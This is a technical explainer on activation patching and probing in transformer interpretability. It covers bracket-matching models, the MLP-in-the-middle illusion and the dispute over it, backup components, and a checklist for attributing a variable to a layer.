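Bracket matching is a clearer case of a variable that can be read from a model but that the model may not need. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on balanced strings such as `([{}])`. To close a bracket correctly, the model needs the type of the most recent bracket still open. The strings had 20 to 40 bracket types and up to 18 levels of nesting. Each model had two layers with one attention head each, and most models had 64 residual coordinates.

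A linear probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth in the main model, and in harder versions of the task the probe explained 71 to 89 percent of the variation in depth. But removing the depth directions barely affected how well the models closed brackets opened at least ten positions earlier.

When the model has to close a bracket, the head in the second and last layer (layer 1) puts about 98 percent of its attention weight on the matching opening bracket. Blocking this connection lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

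Sharma and colleagues then used activation patching to find where the bracket type arrives. In the base run, they replaced the opening bracket with one of another type, which made the model choose the wrong closing bracket. They restored the residual state from the correct run at the position where the model makes this choice:

| Restored state | Recovery |
|---|---|
| After the embedding | About 0 |
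| After layer-0 attention | About 0 |
| After the layer-0 MLP | About 0 |
| After layer-1 attention | 1 |
| After the layer-1 MLP | 1 |

The recovery of about 0 just before layer-1 attention shows that the position doesn't yet hold the bracket type. The recovery of 1 just after it is not a discovery, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Layer-1 attention is the last operation that can bring in information from other positions, so everything after it depends only on the state they restored, and recovery would be 1 for any task.

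Only the layer-1 attention delta is added between these two points, so it must bring the bracket type. Patching it alone should recover almost the full effect, although Sharma and colleagues patched only whole states. Patching the layer-0 MLP delta at this position would reveal nothing about the bracket type. Patching the layer-1 MLP delta might change the answer, but only because attention has already passed the bracket type to that MLP.

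### What the depth result leaves open

The models in this experiment may still use depth. The score covers only which type of bracket comes next, and depth alone doesn't determine that. Depth does determine when a string may end and when it has reached its maximum nesting, but the score covers neither. By contrast, in the weight-sparse model that chose between `]` and `]]`, the answer depended directly on depth.

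Sharma and colleagues trained the probes on states after the last block. If they also removed the probe directions there, the edit came after all attention and could not have shown whether depth helps the head find the matching bracket. In a separate test, they removed the probe directions from the head's queries and keys, and the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They report no control with random directions for this test, which removed 8 to 32 directions from a 64-dimensional space, so some of the drop may not be specific to the probe directions. Still, the probe directions may help the head choose where to attend.

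A probe read the type of the open bracket from the residual stream with perfect accuracy, yet removing the probe's direction did much less harm than blocking attention. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses this variable in the attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But after attention, the model computes its answer from the residual state at the position where it answers, so the bracket type has to be there in some form. The effect was more likely small because removing the probe's direction left enough of the information for the output to use.

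The mechanism's location also varies between training runs. One model with the same design reached similar accuracy with its layer-0 attention specialised for matching instead. In a simple subject-verb agreement task, Sharma and colleagues reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models by blocking one connection in layer 1. In the fourth, they had to block both layers.

### A one-dimensional switch traced through attention

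In an earlier study, *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) also used attention patches to find a variable, and theirs does lie along one direction. They gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and asked for the capital, with an instruction either to follow the statement or to ignore it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and scored a pair of prompts as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions.

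They patched only attention deltas at the last token, reasoning that attention must bring information from the context there. Patching layers 12 to 16 together was enough to switch the answer from "London" to "Paris" or back. When the instruction was to follow the context, however, the answer became likely only after layer 24. This suggests that the earlier layers bring the instruction to the last token and a later layer uses it to select the answer.

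Minder and colleagues then fitted a single direction in the residual state after layer 16 so that swapping the value along it between the two instructions would switch the answer. To test it, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value to 6 for following the context or −6 for ignoring it. The fine-tuned model got 83 percent of pairs right, compared with 95 percent with the written instruction. The same direction worked in the version without this fine-tuning, which reached 73 percent without any examples. Directions found the same way also worked in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

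The switch passes part of the register test. The same value leads to different answers for different questions, so later layers must combine it with the rest of the prompt, but the task never requires the model to update it. Minder and colleagues did not patch any MLP deltas, so the MLPs in layers 12 to 16 could still respond to the patched attention and may have written part of the value that the fitted direction picks up.

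## Patches that mislead: the MLP-in-the-middle illusion and backup components

Minder and colleagues found their switch by fitting a direction to a residual state. The same kind of fitting can also produce a direction that changes the answer when patched in a layer the model doesn't use for the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. A layer that matters can also look unimportant when other layers make up for its loss.

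### The indirect-object task

Both problems came to light in work on one small task, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls indirect object identification. GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 above that of the repeated name, and it was the higher of the two 99.3 percent of the time. The right name is less often the top prediction, because a third word can outrank both names. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), it came first in 79.7 percent of cases.

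Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred.
2. At the last token, four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads, pick this up and write a signal that steers later heads away from the repeated name.
3. In layers 9 and 10, name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

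The signal in step 2 mostly encodes name position, meaning whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Name position has only two values, so a single direction could represent it.

To change only the position, Makelov and colleagues paired prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the same text beginning "Then, John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, so transferring the answer would change nothing. Transferring the position should make the name movers attend to the wrong name, and the model should say "John". The usual recovery formula doesn't work here because the two runs have nearly the same logit difference. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much of that difference a patch removes:

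share removed = 1 − (patched difference / original difference)

At 100 percent, the model on average no longer prefers either name. A complete reversal of its preference would be 200 percent.

### A direction that works in a layer that does not

The MLP in layer 8 comes after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small could still do the task when any one MLP other than the first was removed. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless fitted a direction to this MLP's neuron activations at the last token, using distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues applied to arithmetic. They fitted another direction to the residual state after layer 8 for comparison, and tested both on names, objects, places and a sentence pattern not used for fitting.

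| What the patch replaces | Share of logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Fitted direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Fitted direction in that state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

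Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching every neuron slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect disappeared without its null-space part, which the output matrix maps to zero. This is odd, because patching that part alone has no effect on the delta.

### The arithmetic of the illusion

Two neurons are enough to reproduce the effect. Neuron 1 varies with the name order, but the output matrix multiplies it by 0. Neuron 2 would change the answer if it became active, but it is 0 for both name orders. If w is the vector that neuron 2 writes to the residual stream, then:

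delta = 0 × n₁ + w × n₂

Let the neurons be (−1, 0) in the base run and (1, 0) in the source run. The delta is then 0 in both. Now patch along the direction u = (1, 1)/√2. The value along u is −1/√2 in the base run and 1/√2 in the source run, a difference of √2, so the patched neurons are:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The delta is now w, and the answer changes. Replacing both neurons gives (1, 0), which leaves the delta at 0 and the answer unchanged.

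The direction patch works because it uses the variation in neuron 1 to switch on neuron 2. Makelov and colleagues call neuron 1 disconnected and neuron 2 dormant. Patching along either neuron alone does not change the output, because (1, 0) changes only the neuron that the output matrix ignores and (0, 1) replaces a 0 with a 0. The effect is strongest when the direction mixes the two equally. The direction in GPT-2 small came close to this, with a component of length about 0.65 in the null space and one of about 0.75 outside it.

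Patching the delta avoids the problem in this example. The two deltas are identical, so d_source − d_base is zero, and a patch along any direction adds nothing. In a real MLP, the deltas usually differ a little, and a fitted direction might use that difference, but it cannot use variation that the output matrix discards.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, make the comparison in GPT-2 small. They fitted one direction at each of several sites and measured how often patching it produced the predicted name. In layer 8, the success rate was 4 percent for the MLP's neurons, 0 percent for the MLP delta and about 48 percent for the attention delta. For the residual state, the success rate rose from about 11 percent before the layer to about 69 percent after it. Attention writes the variable in this case, and patching deltas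 identifies the right layer.

### Why such directions are probably common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between a layer that writes a variable and a later layer that reads it, and they call this the MLP-in-the-middle illusion. The MLP's input matrix carries the variable from the residual stream into the neurons, whether or not the MLP does anything useful with it. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 residual coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the delta. The same matrix can write in every direction of the stream, so some pattern of neuron activity would write the variable if it occurred.

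If this is right, the MLP's trained weights should hardly matter. To test this, Makelov and colleagues generated an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real ones. They fitted a direction to its neurons, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. The effect was larger than with the real MLP. A successful patch of this kind is therefore poor evidence that the MLP has learned anything about the task. Fitting 100 directions instead of one made the illusion slightly stronger.

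The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit a fact in layers where tracing finds little sign of it. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated a ROME edit by changing the neuron activations along a single direction. When they removed the direction's null-space part, the edit's success score fell below 0.001, where 1 would mean certainty in the new answer. ROME can thus build a new connection from the subject to an answer in any layer whose neurons vary with the subject, whether or not that layer held the old fact.

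### Safer in the residual stream, but not immune

The signal from the S-inhibition heads can reach the name movers through the residual stream without passing through the layer-8 MLP. It can't bypass the residual state itself, which sums everything that earlier layers wrote at that position. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend fitting directions at bottlenecks like this one. The conference version of their paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) calls patches there "safer and less prone to illusions". Nanda's *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* later repeated that the problem arises especially when researchers search single layers.

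The direction in the residual state after layer 8 also passed several other tests. Removing the part of it that the name movers' queries can't read barely changed its effect. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a second direction, computed from how the name movers' attention responds to small changes in the state. Among all heads and MLPs, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along it for the two name orders.

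But a bottleneck doesn't rule out the illusion, as another small network from the 2023 paper shows. It has three hidden values and simply copies its input:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Every route from input to output passes through h, and h₃ carries the value. With x = 1 in the base run and x = 5 in the source run, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would give the same output, but this patch leaves h₃ unchanged.

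The illusion is also harder to detect here. In the MLP, replacing all the neurons had no effect, which made the fitted direction suspect. At a bottleneck, replacing the whole state transfers the real variable, so the full patch and the fitted-direction patch both succeed. In a residual stream, the illusion would need one part of the state that varies but that later layers don't use, and another that they use but that doesn't vary. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the state after layer 8 that no later component uses. However, the three name movers together read only 192 of the state's 768 dimensions, so many directions may be irrelevant to this task.

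### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu and colleagues accept the algebra but dispute calling the effect an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next matrix maps to zero, so a direction with a null-space part may still be a legitimate distributed representation. In the copying network, their main example, the true direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test used to reject the MLP direction would also reject the correct one.

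This counterexample depends on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the unit vector a direction patch normally uses. At unit length it becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, the difference between the runs along it is 4/√5, and each unit along it adds √5 to the output. The patched output is then 1 + 4 = 5, so the true direction passes. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the mismatch, but rescaling removes it. This gives Makelov and colleagues little support, because the illusory direction passes too. The output is a single number, so only one direction in h affects it, and both candidates reduce to that direction.

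The test works in the two-neuron MLP. Removing the null-space part of (1, 1)/√2 leaves the direction (0, 1), and patching along it has no effect because neuron 2 is 0 in both runs. The test can therefore detect an illusory direction in a layer that the variable bypasses, but it may fail in a layer that the variable passes through.

The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains the variable in two directions whose effects cancel. In the two-neuron example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises neuron 2 by 1, while patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1. A full patch does both, so neuron 2 doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues had already discussed this possibility in the 2023 paper. They thought it unlikely, because almost every MLP between two communicating layers would have to contain such a cancelling pair, and because random weights produce the same result. They also concede that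 their judgement assumes attention layers and MLPs are meaningful units. In the copying network, rotating the hidden values turns the illusory direction into the "true" one.

Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch flipped only 4.2 percent of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a share of logit difference can be misleading, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. That isn't the situation here, because GPT-2 small starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7 percent of the logit difference lowers them to about 6 to 1. Four heads write the position signal, so few components could flip the answer alone, but three with an effect of this size would be enough together.

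The reply's criticism of the factual-recall experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one answer and may not generalise to other facts. The indirect-object results don't have this weakness.

Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the 2024 version of the original paper, which still uses the word "illusion". The disagreement is mostly about what to call a direction that works only when a researcher patches it. Both sides conclude that the attention heads in layers 7 and 8 supply the name position and that the layer-8 MLP as a whole contributes little or nothing.

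### Backup components

Ablation can fail in the opposite way and miss a component that matters. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the right name, called backup name movers, began to do so. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found similar behaviour in whole layers, where removing one attention layer made another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for a model to develop backups.

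McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLPs lower the score of the most likely next token. This can also hide the importance of earlier layers. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference and a late MLP subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Removing the name mover causes a backup head to add 1.5 and the MLP to subtract only 0.5, for a total of 1. The measured drop is 1, although the name mover contributed 3. Holding the later layers' deltas at their values from the unedited run would give a drop of 3.

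A variable can also seem to be missing because several heads share it. Wu and colleagues fitted directions to each layer-8 head separately, and every head had a success rate of 0 percent. The two most important heads, 6 and 10, together reached less than 20 percent, while the layer's whole attention delta reached 48 percent. Their measure counts only flipped answers, so a head that shifted the logits without flipping the answer would also score 0. For this variable, it is better to patch the whole delta before trying individual heads.

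### Sufficient patches, unnecessary components

A component can be dispensable even when no backup responds to its removal. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses a simplified network in which each component i adds a fixed vector vᵢ to the residual stream, scaled by an amount αᵢ that depends on the input x:

F(x) = F₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ(x) vᵢ

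F₀ is everything else in the stream. A linear readout turns F into one number, whose sign is the model's decision. If one unit of vᵢ adds βᵢ to the readout, then for a base input B and a source input A:

effect of patching component i = βᵢ [αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)]

effect of removing component i = −βᵢ αᵢ(B)

Patching a component measures how much it differs between the runs, while removing it measures how much it contributes in the base run. Neither measurement bounds the other. Khemais proves that for some pairs of inputs, patching any single component flips the decision but removing any single component doesn't.

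For example, suppose the rest of the network contributes 1 to the readout, and two components each contribute −2 on the base input and +2 on the source input.

| Intervention | Readout on base input | Readout on source input |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 5 |
| Replace one component with its value from the other run | 1 | 1 |
| Remove one component | −1 | 3 |
| Remove both components | 1 | 1 |

Patching either component from the source into the base run flips the decision from negative to positive, with a recovery of 0.5. Removing either one doesn't flip the decision. A researcher who relied on single removals would conclude that neither component matters, and might think a backup had compensated, although the remaining component writes exactly what it did before. Patching either component from the base into the source run doesn't flip the decision either, because the constant contribution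 of 1 favours a positive answer.

Removing both components makes the readout 1 for both inputs, the midpoint between −3 and 5. Khemais calls this conditional collapse and proves that it happens exactly when the removed contributions are equal and opposite on the two inputs and nothing else in the readout distinguishes the inputs. The model is then right on one input and wrong on the other, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50 percent, the same as guessing, but all its errors are in the same direction.

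The formulas assume that removing one component leaves the others unchanged. This assumption fails within a transformer block, where the MLP reads what attention has just written, and Khemais derives a correction for that case. In 39 experiments on small transformers trained on an artificial task, the simplified model predicted the effect of removals less well when this interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 experiments suggested that the predictions were reliable when the interaction was below a certain threshold, but this didn't hold in the other 25. The theory shows that the two tests can disagree without any repair, but not how often they do in large language models.

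### Checks for a claim about a delta

These tests help to establish that a particular layer writes a variable into the residual stream:

1. Patch the whole delta before looking for directions in it. If only a fitted direction has an effect, the patch may have created the variable.
2. Fit directions to deltas or residual states rather than to neuron activations. If the neurons are the object of study, repeat the patch without the direction's null-space part, rescaled to unit length.
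3. Test fitted directions on new words and sentence patterns, and compare them with directions fitted to an MLP with random weights.
4. Compare the patched delta with the deltas in unedited runs. After the illusory patch, the layer-8 MLP wrote much more about name position than it normally does.
5. Include prompt pairs in which the variable differs but the answer is the same, to check that the patch isn't simply transferring the answer.
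6. Patch the residual state just before and just after the layer. If the variable is already there beforehand, the layer may only be passing it on or amplifying it.
7. Patch in both directions, and remove the delta both alone and together with other candidates.
8. After a removal, check whether later deltas have changed. If they have, repeat the test with those deltas held at their original values.
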